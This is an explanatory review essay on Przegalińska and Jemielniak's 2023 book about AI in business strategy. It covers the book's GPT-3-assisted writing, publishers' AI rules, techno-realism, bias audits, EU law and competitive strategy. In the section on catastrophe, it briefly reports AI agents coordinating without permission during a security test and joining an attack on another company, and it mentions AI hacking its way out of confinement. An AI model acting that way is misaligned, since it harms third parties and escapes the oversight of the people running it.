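# Aleksandra Przegalińska and Dariusz Jemielniak's "Strategizing AI in Business and Education" (2023)

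## The book, how it was written and how it was received

*Strategizing AI in Business and Education* (2023), by Aleksandra Przegalińska and Dariusz Jemielniak, is a 75-page book about how firms should fit artificial intelligence (AI) into their strategy. Both authors work at Kozminski University, a business school in Warsaw. Cambridge University Press published the book online on 21 March 2023 and in print on 6 April as one of its "Elements", which are longer than journal articles and shorter than most monographs. J.-C. Spender of Rutgers Business School edits the series it belongs to, Elements in Business Strategy, which also includes Dörfler's *What Every CEO Should Know About AI*.

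Przegalińska (Cambridge drops the accent from her name) is a philosopher by training. She took her doctorate at the University of Warsaw in 2014 with a thesis on the phenomenology of virtual beings, then gained her habilitation, the Polish qualification above the doctorate, in management. She is now Kozminski's vice-rector for innovation and AI. Jemielniak is a management scholar whose earlier books include *The New Knowledge Workers* (2012) and *Thick Big Data* (2020), which is about doing social science with digital data. The two had already co-written *Collaborative Society* (2020), about how technology helps people cooperate, and they describe the new book as taking a similar approach.

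### Machine learning and language models

In machine learning, a program derives its own rules from examples. To catch fraudulent payments, someone could write the rules by hand, such as flagging any large transfer to a new account. Or they could feed a program millions of past payments and let it adjust its internal numbers until its predictions match what happened. This is supervised learning if every example comes with the right answer, "fraud" or "not fraud". In unsupervised learning, the examples have no answers, and the program looks for groups and patterns in the data. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a score and shifts towards the actions that score well. Programs came to master the board game Go this way.

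Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and passes the results on, and training adjusts these weights to reduce the error in the final output. The layers let the network build useful features for itself from raw pixels or words, which engineers used to do by hand. In their first chapter, Przegalińska and Jemielniak instead distinguish deep learning from ordinary machine learning by its ability to learn from unstructured or unlabelled data. That does not really separate the two, since older methods also find groups in unlabelled data and many deep networks learn from labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rules a deep network follows, so it can absorb the gaps and prejudices of its data without anyone noticing. Its developers often cannot explain a particular output, which is why such systems are commonly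 called black boxes.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict text, which lets it produce text too. Given the words "The invoice is due on", it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, with a fair probability for "Friday" and almost none for "giraffe". The software picks a fragment, adds it to the passage and repeats. The model treats the probability of a whole text as the product P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …, where each w is a fragment. Training adjusts the model's weights to make that product as high as possible for text that people wrote.

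GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model of this sort with 175 billion weights. Its network design, the transformer, lets it use all the earlier words of a passage to predict the next one. Users can steer GPT-3 with a prompt, which is an instruction or an opening text. They can also tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen texts until its output takes on the subject and style of those texts. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so the model can produce fluent false statements as easily as true ones.

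### Aim and contents

In the introduction, Przegalińska and Jemielniak say they aim to describe AI in business and in public perception clearly and as it currently stands, avoiding both utopian and apocalyptic accounts. In the Polish edition, *AI w strategii*, the introduction also summarises every chapter. They complain that almost half of the firms that call themselves AI companies have little to do with AI, a figure they take from a 2019 Forbes article, and that management gurus promise doom to anyone who fails to adopt it. This makes it hard for managers to avoid overvaluing or undervaluing the technology, and even harder to decide where to introduce it so that it improves the organisation rather than just adding to the hype.

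Przegalińska and Jemielniak think their approach is unusual because it looks at AI through collaboration, accessibility, openness and democratization. They use "democratization" to mean that people and firms without specialist skills or large budgets become able to build and use AI. They see the technology as caught between an oligopoly that encourages the use of black-box models and a movement for open algorithms. They also see a downside to easy access, and cite deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or sound) as an early warning.

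The book has nine chapters between its introduction and conclusions. Cambridge counts the introduction as chapter 1, but Przegalińska and Jemielniak do not, so it is safer to refer to chapters by title.

- "AI is here. What now?" covers the state of machine learning, which by the authors' reckoning entered a phase of deployment and contact with reality in 2018.
- "AI evangelism and snake oil sales" deals with fake AI, meaning products or firms whose advertising claims AI while they use little or none, and offers advice on reading between the lines.
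- "Techno-realism: red pill, blue pill – you don't have to choose" sets out the position that neither utopian nor doomsday pictures help people understand the change under way.
- "Finding a place for AI in strategy" is about where a firm can begin, and suggests building on the data analysis and reporting it already does.
- "Competitive advantage reinvented" goes back to Michael Porter's generic strategies, his basic ways for a firm to compete, and favours focus on a narrow group of customers.
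- "The rise of natural language understanding in business: case of marketing" takes GPT-3 and two other transformer models, GPT-J and BERT, as its case study.
- "Democratizing and anti-competitive aspects of AI" turns on coopetition, or cooperation between firms that also compete with each other.
- "Collaborative AI" makes the case for people and AI working jointly on management tasks, and takes in the trouble firms have with too much data or too little.
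- "The day after tomorrow" is speculation about the distant future, including xenobots, tiny artificial organisms made of living cells.

The chapter titles and summaries do not match perfectly. Przegalińska and Jemielniak promise to distinguish access to AI from its democratization in the chapter "Collaborative AI", but the word "democratizing" is in the title of the previous chapter. Education appears in the book's title but in no chapter title. It may have been a late addition, since the imprint page of the Polish edition (Przegalińska and Jemielniak, 2023) gives the original title as *Artificial Intelligence and Business Strategy: The Winner takes it AI*.

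### The date of the text

The text is older than the publication date suggests. The latest dated publication in the English edition's bibliography is a Guardian report of 29 March 2022 on a program that beat bridge champions, and the latest access date is 5 April 2022. The Polish edition opens with a picture from DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, dated 29 October 2022. These dates all precede OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought language models to the general public, on 30 November 2022.

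The research seems to have ended in spring 2022, though work on the illustrations continued that autumn. Later corrections are possible, but they cannot have changed the book's framework much. ChatGPT is absent from the bibliography, the introduction and the opening of the first chapter, even in the Polish edition, whose cover was made with a version of the image generator Midjourney released in March 2023. The introduction still describes GPT-3 as "one of the largest text generators in the world". By the time Przegalińska and Jemielniak were promoting the book, they were using ChatGPT themselves and had it summarise an excerpt from their introduction.

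Przegalińska and Jemielniak wrote about language models when few people outside the technology industry had tried one. Any forecast of theirs that came true therefore deserves more credit than it would have if made a year later. Their practical advice on particular tools has also had more time to become outdated.

### GPT-3 as a writing tool

Przegalińska and Jemielniak described language models in the book and also used one in writing it. They expected research, data analysis and writing with AI to become modern practice in the coming years, and used the book as a trial of this approach.

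Each chapter opens with a summary generated by what Przegalińska and Jemielniak call OpenAI's TL;DR mechanism, after the internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read". A user put the abbreviation at the end of a passage, and the model's most likely continuation was a summary, because people on the internet tend to follow the abbreviation with one. For the main text, they tuned GPT-3 and had it draft some passages, which they set in a different typeface. They reviewed, edited and updated these passages until the content agreed with their own views and they could take responsibility for the final version, though they sometimes quote the model word for word. They also used the model for bibliographical research. The book ends with a reading list that GPT-3 recommended and an account of how they trained and used the model.

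The summary of "AI is here. What now?" makes three points: AI is here to stay and will become more common, people should be realistic about its potential and limits, and there will be a period of adjustment, as with any new technology. These points are true, but so general that they could fit almost any chapter. The summary omits chess and go, with which the chapter begins, and the kinds of machine learning. The Polish publisher reprinted the same sentences on the back cover as a summary of the whole book.

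The typeface is a good idea, but it has a limit. It shows readers which passages began with the model, but after the editing nobody can tell which words in them are the model's, except where the authors quote it directly. Readers therefore have to rely on the authors' checking, which missed some errors. According to the Polish text of the first chapter, the program AlphaGo Zero defeated the go champion Ke Jie in a three-game match in 2018. Ke Jie lost that match in 2017 to an earlier AlphaGo, and the authors report this too, one paragraph before. AlphaGo Zero became known for beating other versions of the program. The same chapter credits "Amara Lee" with Roy Amara's well-known remark that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Fluent, nearly right mistakes of this kind are typical of language models, although people make them too. Whoever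 drafted these lines, the authors have accepted responsibility for them.

The oddities in the bibliography look more like the work of reference software than of a language model, although models of GPT-3's generation readily invented references. The odd entries are perhaps careless, but they refer to real publications. Several cite a journal's review of a famous book where one would expect the book itself. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, for example, is listed under the name of its reviewer, Norman Draper. A paper on engineered bacteria that produce succinate also appears among the works on management.

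According to the introduction, the book ends with a discussion of GPT-3's weaknesses, strengths and challenges. Przegalińska assessed the next generation of tools in a later book with Tamilla Triantoro, *Converging Minds* (2024), also written with AI. In *Jak zostać ludzkim jednorożcem w erze algorytmów?*, a review of its Polish edition, Jaskowska (2024) quotes Przegalińska and Triantoro as saying that they used ChatGPT with the search engine Bing for research and generating content, and Bard and Claude for specialised functions. They found ChatGPT excellent at producing ideas and a basic structure for chapters, but less useful where the subject called for nuanced human understanding. The bland summary of "AI is here. What now?" fits that second observation.

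### The disclosure and publishers' rules

Cambridge University Press had no AI policy when Przegalińska and Jemielniak were writing the book. It published its first on 14 March 2023, one week before the book went online, according to Times Higher Education's *First AI ethics policy unveiled by Cambridge University Press* (2023). Under the four principles in the press's announcement, *Cambridge launches AI research ethics policy*, authors must declare and clearly explain their use of AI, may not list an AI tool as an author, must follow the rules on plagiarism, and remain accountable for the accuracy, integrity and originality of their work.

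Przegalińska and Jemielniak had anticipated most of this. They declare their use of GPT-3 in the introduction, mark the passages, list only themselves as authors and explicitly accept responsibility. Responsibility is also the ground on which the press excludes machines from authorship. Drafting text, which a model can do, is among the criteria in Cambridge University Press' *Authorship and contributorship for books*, but every author must also agree to answer for the work, which a program cannot do. The plagiarism rule is harder to satisfy, because it forbids presenting other people's words or ideas without citation, and GPT-3's output does not identify the texts behind it. An editor can verify the claims in such a passage but may still not know where it came from.

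Two additions in Cambridge University Press' *AI Policy for Content Creators* (2024) would make the same experiment harder today. First, authors should not generate images or other content unless the copyright permissions are clear for both the tool's training material and its output. That condition would be hard to meet with DALL·E 2 and Midjourney pictures like those in the Polish edition, though another publisher issued that edition. Second, nobody should put Cambridge content, including manuscripts under consideration, into a generative AI tool without the rights holder's explicit permission and safeguards for confidentiality. This rule would affect machine summaries of every chapter, because someone has to give the tool the chapters to produce them.

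The University of Chicago Press has gone further. Its *AI Guidelines* prohibit authors from using AI to write or rewrite text or to generate arguments, so the passages in the second typeface could not appear in a Chicago book, even clearly marked. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, reports an Oxford University Press survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear on when they should disclose AI use. The book looks careful by comparison, since it marked individual passages in early 2023.

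### Reception

The Warsaw publisher MT Biznes published the Polish edition in 2023 as *AI w strategii: Rewolucja sztucznej inteligencji w zarządzaniu* ("AI in strategy: the artificial intelligence revolution in management"), translated by Wojciech Pędzich. Midjourney generated the cover image from prompts Jemielniak wrote. The back cover promotes the book as the first, or certainly one of the first, by Polish authors on how AI is changing business, which may be true.

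The book has received moderate attention from scholars. An undated count by Cambridge lists 16 works that cite it, which is not many for a subject as crowded as AI in business. There seems to be no scholarly review of it in English or Polish. Jaskowska's article on *Converging Minds* comes closest, but it mentions *AI w strategii* only once, in a list of Przegalińska's publications, and doesn't discuss its argument.

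## Techno-realism about hype, catastrophe and bias

Przegalińska and Jemielniak use the term "techno-realism" for their view that utopian and doomsday pictures of AI are both unhelpful. In the introduction they compare the doomsday picture to *The Terminator* and the utopian one to a view through rose-tinted glasses. A group of American writers had already published a manifesto for "technorealism" in 1998, which took much the same view of the internet.

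The practical conclusion, which Przegalińska and Jemielniak leave mostly implicit, is that an organisation should reason from what AI systems already do in use. They say that until a few years before they wrote, people discussing AI mostly speculated about its prospects. By the time they wrote, organisations had introduced it in agriculture, law, trade, finance, education and health care, so managers had results to look at.

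This is good advice against hype, which mostly concerns products people can inspect. It is weaker against warnings of catastrophe, which are largely about systems nobody has built yet, so the record of present systems settles only part of the question.

### Fake AI and the 2019 survey

Fake AI is the book's main example of hype. According to Przegalińska and Jemielniak, AI is so popular that many firms overuse the word in their marketing to attract investors. The business school HEC Paris reports that startups with an AI label can attract 15 to 50% more funding than other technology firms. The label is also easy to fake, because customers and investors usually see only what a product delivers, and people working out of sight can often deliver the same thing.

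The book takes its claim that almost half of self-described AI firms have little to do with AI from the Forbes article, which relies on a single survey, MMC Ventures' *The State of AI 2019* (2019). MMC, a London venture capital firm, reviewed the activities, focus and funding of 2,830 supposed AI startups in 13 European countries. It found evidence in 1,580 cases (56%) that AI was material to what the company offered its customers. MMC rounded this up to "approximately 60%", so the press release from Barclays (2019), its partner on the report, gave the share with little evidence of AI as 40%. The unrounded share is 44%, so "almost half" is closer to the data than the 40% reported in the news.

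As The Quint noted from the Forbes article, the startups were not necessarily "self-described" AI firms. Often a third-party website that classifies companies had given them the label, and MMC did not establish how many had misled anyone. MMC's test was also fairly light. Its head of research, David Kelnar, told Forbes, as quoted in beSpacific's *The hype vs the facts about startups using AI*, that the team had looked at each company's website, materials and product documents. This test could miss a firm that used machine learning without publicising it, and might pass one that merely wrote about it.

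The survey is a good reason to distrust the label "AI startup". But Przegalińska and Jemielniak should not have said that almost half of the firms claiming to use AI were pretending, because the survey does not show that.

It is also old. MMC Ventures expected the line between AI companies and other software firms to blur and then disappear, and it has blurred, since any software firm can now rent a language model and add it to a product. This leaves more room for lies about how much of the work the AI does. In April 2025, US prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that the app used AI to complete purchases in online shops. Prosecutors say the app's automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the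 purchases by hand. They also allege that Saniger hid the rate from investors and most employees, so reading between the lines, as the book advises, would not have been enough to catch this.

Przegalińska and Jemielniak sometimes give in to hype themselves. They complain about gurus who promise doom to firms without AI, yet in "AI is here. What now?" they call it undeniable that every firm will soon have to rely on AI or drop out of the market. Their evidence is an analogy with e-business. In the late 1990s the software company Oracle predicted that within five years people would stop talking about e-business and talk only about business, and the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers ran a similar advertisement in 2000. Przegalińska and Jemielniak admit that these predictions were a good few years out but find their direction faultless. However, both companies had e-business services to sell,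 and a salesperson's correct prediction about one technology is weak evidence about another. An error of a few years also matters a great deal to a manager deciding when to spend the money.

### Catastrophe and the middle ground

The title of the chapter on techno-realism, "red pill, blue pill – you don't have to choose", refers to *The Matrix*. The film's hero must choose between a red pill that reveals the truth and a blue pill that lets him go on living in an illusion. The reference is slightly unlucky, because one of the choices in the film is right, and one of the extreme views of AI could be right too.

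Przegalińska and Jemielniak claim only that doomsday scenarios are not much use for understanding the current revolution. That is defensible, but a scenario can be useless to a manager and still describe a real risk. A reader could easily mistake the claim for an answer to how likely the scenarios are. A position is also not true just because it lies between two others. If one engineer says that a bridge can bear ten tonnes and another says two, the average is no reason to believe it can bear six.

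Utopia and doom may not be opposite ends of one scale. In *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) defend a middle position much like techno-realism, between a "dogmatic" narrative, in which better technology solves society's problems, and a "skeptical" one, which stresses unacceptable risks. They call both incomplete rather than wrong. But they concede that people who fear very powerful future AI do not fit the scheme, because such people share the dogmatists' assumption that the systems will work all too well and the sceptics' conclusion that we should slow down. Someone halfway between the utopians and the doomsayers would therefore still expect enormously powerful AI, which is hardly the sober view that Przegalińska and Jemielniak have in mind.

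Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, reject as untenable the middle ground of recognising AI's harms while keeping room for responsible use. They locate the problems in the systems and the companies behind them, so users cannot solve these problems by using AI responsibly.

A techno-realist can reply by making a claim about how AI changes things instead of defending a midpoint. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that utopian and dystopian visions both mistakenly treat AI as something like a separate species rather than a technology like electricity. They do not offer this view as a compromise, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between it and *AI 2027*,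 a scenario of very rapid progress to superintelligence.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, replace the single scale with a chart with two axes. One is how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks between what AI can do and what changes as a result. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and expect the pace of transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's capabilities improve. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, retells their example from medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so it makes sense to ask whether the trials could work differently.

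This gives techno-realism the justification it lacks. If organisations are the bottleneck, managers have good reason to study how AI works inside them, even if the technology advances very fast. Kapoor and colleagues also take the dangers seriously. They want a broad range of defences, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suspects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

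A more serious difficulty is that bottlenecks slow only effects that depend on organisations adopting AI. They do less against a system that causes harm on its own. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had coordinated without permission during a security test and joined an attack on another company. In *Big AI to humanity*, the lawyer and programmer Butterick (2026) shares Przegalińska and Jemielniak's impatience with science-fiction scenarios, arguing that they express fear and do not help policy. But Butterick grants that one part of them, AI hacking its way out of confinement, is plausible and already happening.

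Techno-realists recommend reasoning from what existing systems do. Anyone who does that now has to take part of the doomsday scenario seriously, although none of this shows that a catastrophe is likely.

### Deepfakes, opaque models and bias

Some harms from AI already exist, such as the deepfakes that Przegalińska and Jemielniak cite as an early warning. They also promise to look for dangers that arise when people use AI inappropriately. One study in their bibliography shows why fake images already worried people. In *AI-Synthesized Faces Are Indistinguishable from Real Faces and More Trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 315 people to tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. The participants were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another group rated the generated faces as a little more trustworthy than the real ones.

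Przegalińska and Jemielniak contrast opaque models with openness and decentralised, networked ways of working. Open models help researchers, but outsiders can also learn a lot about a closed model by testing it on cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. Researchers found the best-known example of bias in commercial AI this way. Przegalińska and Jemielniak do not discuss bias in the introduction, but they list Joy Buolamwini's 2017 thesis on this example in the bibliography.

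In the paper that followed, *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which they sorted by skin tone. Overall the programs were right 88 to 94% of the time, but the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Developers could easily miss this gap. In two standard collections of test photographs, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so errors on everyone else had little effect on the average.

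These figures are now out of date. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reported that all three companies had released new versions and cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31% and 23% of these women. Publicity from the first audit seems to have improved the products it covered, but not those of the wider industry.

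Researchers have since found bias in language models too. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had three models match CVs to job descriptions and varied the names on the CVs. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11%. A firm could run a similar check before buying a hiring tool, with little more than a set of CVs and some lists of names.

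### Governance and EU law

In the introduction, Przegalińska and Jemielniak offer mainly principles for governance, including openness, collaboration and data minimalism, which means collecting and processing less data. They do not mention regulation there, although the European Commission had published its draft AI Act in April 2021, about a year before their research seems to have ended. Techno-realism is compatible with regulation, since its 1998 manifesto gave government an important role on the internet.

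The AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes as high-risk most AI systems that employers use to select applicants, monitor staff or decide on promotion and dismissal. In education, it does the same for systems that decide on admissions, assess students' work or watch for cheating in exams. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. An employer or university that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and inform the people affected.

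These duties do not apply yet, because in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Since 2 February 2025, however, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 August 2026 it has also required organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The EU's older data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person, such as rejecting a job application.

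A firm that buys a hiring tool in late 2026 will probably still be using it in December 2027, so it would be wise to ask for the documentation and bias tests before signing.

### Xenobots and the far future

In "The day after tomorrow", the last chapter before the conclusions, Przegalińska and Jemielniak try, in their own words, to predict the unpredictable. They begin with xenobots, and regret that the coronavirus pushed these artificial organisms out of the news in 2019. The date is slightly off, because the original paper, which they list in the bibliography, appeared in January 2020. Kriegman, Blackiston, Levin and Bongard had a program simulate many body shapes and keep varying the ones that moved best. They then built some of the best designs from the skin and heart cells of frog embryos. These xenobots are less than a millimetre wide and crawl because their heart cells contract.

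Przegalińska and Jemielniak then turn to computing and state as fact that proteins are the best hardware so far for processing information. They ask whether synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, could combine with AI to bring about a paradigm shift, and what might lie deeper than deep learning. These questions are fair in a chapter of open speculation, but the claim about proteins is too strong for a book meant to be sober. Brains do some things with far less energy than computers need, but that efficiency comes from whole networks of cells, and chips are much faster at arithmetic. Xenobots don't support the claim. A program designed them, but they have no nervous system and were built to move, not to compute.

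The chapter on living machines is harder to reconcile with techno-realism. Przegalińska and Jemielniak set doomsday scenarios aside because such scenarios do little to explain the present, but living machines are no more relevant to a manager planning next year's budget. If AI's distant future deserves a chapter, so do its possible catastrophes. The next revolution also came from larger and better-trained language models, which the book treats three chapters earlier as a marketing tool, rather than from anything deeper than deep learning.

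## How AI changes competition between firms

In "Competitive advantage reinvented", Przegalińska and Jemielniak revisit the generic strategies that the Harvard economist Michael Porter set out in 1980 and suggest that AI may change which of them works best.

### Generic strategies and the claim about focus

A hypothetical firm that makes work shoes can compete on cost by making an ordinary shoe cheaply enough to profit at a price its rivals cannot match. It can differentiate by making a shoe that buyers across the market consider better and will pay more for, perhaps because the sole lasts twice as long. Or it can focus on one group, such as nurses who stand on hard floors for twelve hours, and serve them better than a firm that has to please everyone.

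Porter later split focus in two, because choosing whom to serve does not determine how a firm wins those customers. A shoemaker that serves nurses must still be either cheaper or better than its rivals in the nurses' eyes. Przegalińska and Jemielniak say that many experts recognise only two ways to compete, cost leadership and prestige, and that Porter lets us add focus. "Prestige" is too narrow a word for differentiation, which can also come from something as practical as a long-lasting sole. Przegalińska and Jemielniak themselves claim that AI, together with technologies such as edge computing (processing data near where it arises), could completely transform business strategy, and that focus may turn out to be the dominant strategy.

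The introduction does not explain why AI should favour focus. The most likely reason is that AI makes it cheaper to tailor products. Suppose the shoemaker has to spend €200,000 to study what nurses need, design a shoe for them and advertise it, and earns €20 on each pair. It recovers the money after selling 10,000 pairs. If AI tools cut the initial cost to €50,000, it needs to sell only 2,500 pairs, so it may become worth making a shoe for a smaller market, such as cheesemakers, who work on wet floors. Edge computing could help with the fitting, because a scanner in the shop could measure a foot and work out the right shape without sending the scan to a distant data centre.

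However, a large shoe company can buy the same tools, spread their cost over far more customers, and sell separate shoes for nurses, cheesemakers and many other groups under one brand. Large firms already tailor what they offer. Hutzschenreuter and Lämmermann (2025), in *What Is Your AI Strategy?*, mention Nike's tool for suggesting shoes that fit and Netflix's personalised recommendations.

Hutzschenreuter and Lämmermann, management scholars at the Technical University of Munich, also describe the AI strategies of three anonymous companies, and none of the three depends on a narrow group of customers. A train builder wants to use a language-model system to cut average project costs by 5 to 10%, so that it can submit lower bids for public contracts. A maker of premium kitchen appliances plans to charge more for ovens that learn to prepare their owners' favourite dishes. A drug company hopes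 to make research cheaper and to tailor doses to individual patients. These are mostly plans, and three examples cannot refute a forecast, but they suggest that AI suits cost leadership and differentiation as well as it suits focus.

AI probably makes more narrow groups of customers worth serving. Whether specialists or large firms end up serving them depends on things that don't come with the AI tools. A firm that sells shoes to nurses, for example, needs the nurses' trust, or knowledge of where the soles crack, learned from years of returned shoes.

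### Where a firm should begin

In "Finding a place for AI in strategy", Przegalińska and Jemielniak suggest that a firm can start from business intelligence, meaning the reports, dashboards and other analysis it already produces. The shoemaker might start with its monthly report of sales by size and shop. It has already collected and cleaned these figures, and a planner already uses them to decide how many pairs to make. It can train a model on past reports and compare the model's forecast of next month's sales with the planner's. If the model does no better, the firm has lost little.

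Hutzschenreuter and Lämmermann likewise advise firms to start by improving skills they already have, because those are the skills they know best. They take this advice from a 2018 article by Thomas Davenport and Rajeev Ronanki that Przegalińska and Jemielniak also list in their bibliography, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence for the advice than it seems.

This route limits a firm to what it already measures. A sales report covers only the shoes the firm makes, so the planner will not learn from it that nurses want a different shoe. Language models give firms another route, because they can work with the emails, complaints and contracts that reports leave out.

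Hutzschenreuter and Lämmermann give managers more detailed help. They pose five questions: where to use AI, what value it adds against competitors, how that value becomes profit, what the firm needs to make it work, and how the firm will cope as the technology changes. The question about profit is the most useful, because a firm can win customers with AI and still lose money on them. They also want AI to fit the rest of the firm's strategy. Rolex, for instance, should be careful about adding AI to watches that people buy for the human craftsmanship.

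Przegalińska and Jemielniak favour transparent over opaque models in general, whereas Hutzschenreuter and Lämmermann say the choice should depend on the stakes. If errors do little harm and affect nobody personally, a firm can judge a system by its results alone. If the system helps to diagnose patients, experts must be able to check how it reaches its decisions. If an insurer's software flags a customer for possible fraud, the insurer owes that customer an explanation in plain language. This advice is more practical than a general preference for transparency. However, Hutzschenreuter and Lämmermann offer no evidence that firms using their framework do better than others, and they call for that comparison themselves.

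### Pioneers and laggards

Przegalińska and Jemielniak expect firms that adopt AI to transform their whole sector as well as themselves, and warn that companies starting now may be too late. They write that pioneers spend heavily for uncertain returns, while laggards and firms that stop after one or two unfinished pilot projects gain nothing from the scale that AI makes possible.

The point about scale makes sense if most of the cost comes at the start. Once the shoemaker has paid for clean data and trained staff, a second and third project cost much less than the first, and if it stops after the pilot, it uses that investment only once. But firms run pilots to find out cheaply whether something works, and sometimes it doesn't. Firms also tend to carry on when their pilots went well, so their success is weak evidence that the others should have continued.

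According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20% of U.S. businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20 to 23% expected to use it within six months. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the months around the new year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

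Growth is harder to judge because the Census Bureau has broadened its question. In November 2025, it stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that, under the old question, the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. Allen also reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work that November, more than twice the share of firms. Part of the difference arises because large firms employ so many people, and some employees presumably use tools their employers haven't adopted.

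AI adoption is growing fast, but about four in five American businesses still did not use AI in spring 2026. This is far from the book's claim that every firm would soon have to rely on AI or drop out. Large firms' lead in adoption is also weak evidence against the idea that AI favours specialists, though a firm's size is not a reliable measure of its focus.

These figures don't measure profits, and the evidence on returns is older and rougher. Hutzschenreuter and Lämmermann cite several studies, published between 2019 and 2023, that put the failure rate of AI projects above 70%. They also mention Zillow, an American property company that wrote off hundreds of millions of dollars after its algorithm overvalued houses. This evidence supports what Przegalińska and Jemielniak say about pioneers, but it gives less support to their criticism of firms that stop, because if most projects fail, many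 of those firms were right to stop.

A latecomer can also buy a much better tool than the pioneers had, often for very little. The Chinese company Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) If the shoemaker used it to answer 100,000 customer emails a year, with 500 tokens of input and 300 of output for each, the model would cost about $400 a year, or a few times that if it works through each answer at length first. The staff who set up the system and check its replies would cost more.

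### The marketing case

In their case study of language models, "The rise of natural language understanding in business: case of marketing", Przegalińska and Jemielniak say the field aims for a system that can understand a document's ideas, including their nuances, from context and converse freely with people. In the introduction, they call their three examples, GPT-3, GPT-J and BERT, text generators.

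That is right for GPT-3 and GPT-J but not really for BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, so it is better at sorting and searching text than at writing it. A marketing department could have used BERT to separate angry reviews from happy ones and GPT-3 to draft replies. The models also differed in who controlled them. Customers could only rent GPT-3 from OpenAI, while anyone could download BERT or GPT-J, a much smaller model from the volunteer group EleutherAI.

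Companies now routinely use such models to write advertisements, social media posts and customer emails. Hutzschenreuter and Lämmermann name Coca-Cola and Kraft Heinz among these companies. Chatbots also answer customers around the clock. People still have to supply much of the judgement, as the newspaper chain Gannett found when it tried using AI to write articles.

Marketing was a good choice of case because a bad draft does little harm if somebody reads it before it goes out, and because tailoring first became cheap in advertising. A shoemaker with only one model of shoe can produce forty versions of an advertisement for it in a morning.

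### Coopetition

In "Democratizing and anti-competitive aspects of AI", Przegalińska and Jemielniak argue that unique data and moving first matter more than ever, which gives firms a reason not to share. But they also argue that working with direct competitors is often the fastest way to get ahead. For example, SAP and Microsoft both sell business software but have announced a partnership to develop generative AI, an arrangement known as coopetition. Progress in AI also relies on open-source models, which Przegalińska and Jemielniak believe give small firms an unprecedented competitive advantage.

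Suppose three small shoemakers each have 5,000 scans of customers' feet, too few to train a good fitting model. If they pool the scans, all three get a better model and can compete with a much larger company that has millions. The shared model gives none of them an edge over the other two, so pooling makes sense only if each sees the large company as a bigger threat than the other two. They would also have to limit the sharing to scans, because competition law generally forbids rivals to share their prices or sales plans.

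Hutzschenreuter and Lämmermann face the same conflict. They tell firms to protect their most important training data, since a competitor could use it to build a similar or better system, but they also call data pooling a powerful instrument. They do not explain how to choose between the two. A sensible rule would be to pool the data that every firm in the industry needs and keep private the data that gives customers a reason to prefer one firm to another.

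The argument about open-source models goes too far. A model that everyone can download gives a small firm no advantage over its competitors, since they can download it too. It can still remove a disadvantage, which is worth a lot to a firm that could never have trained its own model.

### Access, democratization and computing power

Przegalińska and Jemielniak note that people can already apply many AI techniques without writing code. Their introduction does not define the difference between access and democratization, but one can say that a firm has access if it can use a model on somebody else's terms, while AI is democratized to the extent that ordinary firms can also build, change and run it themselves.

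For example, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). A firm that had planned to subscribe could no longer do so. But Moonshot was also about to publish the model's weights, so that other organisations could host and modify the model. Such "open-weight" models are less open than fully open-source software, because the developer may keep the training data and methods secret.

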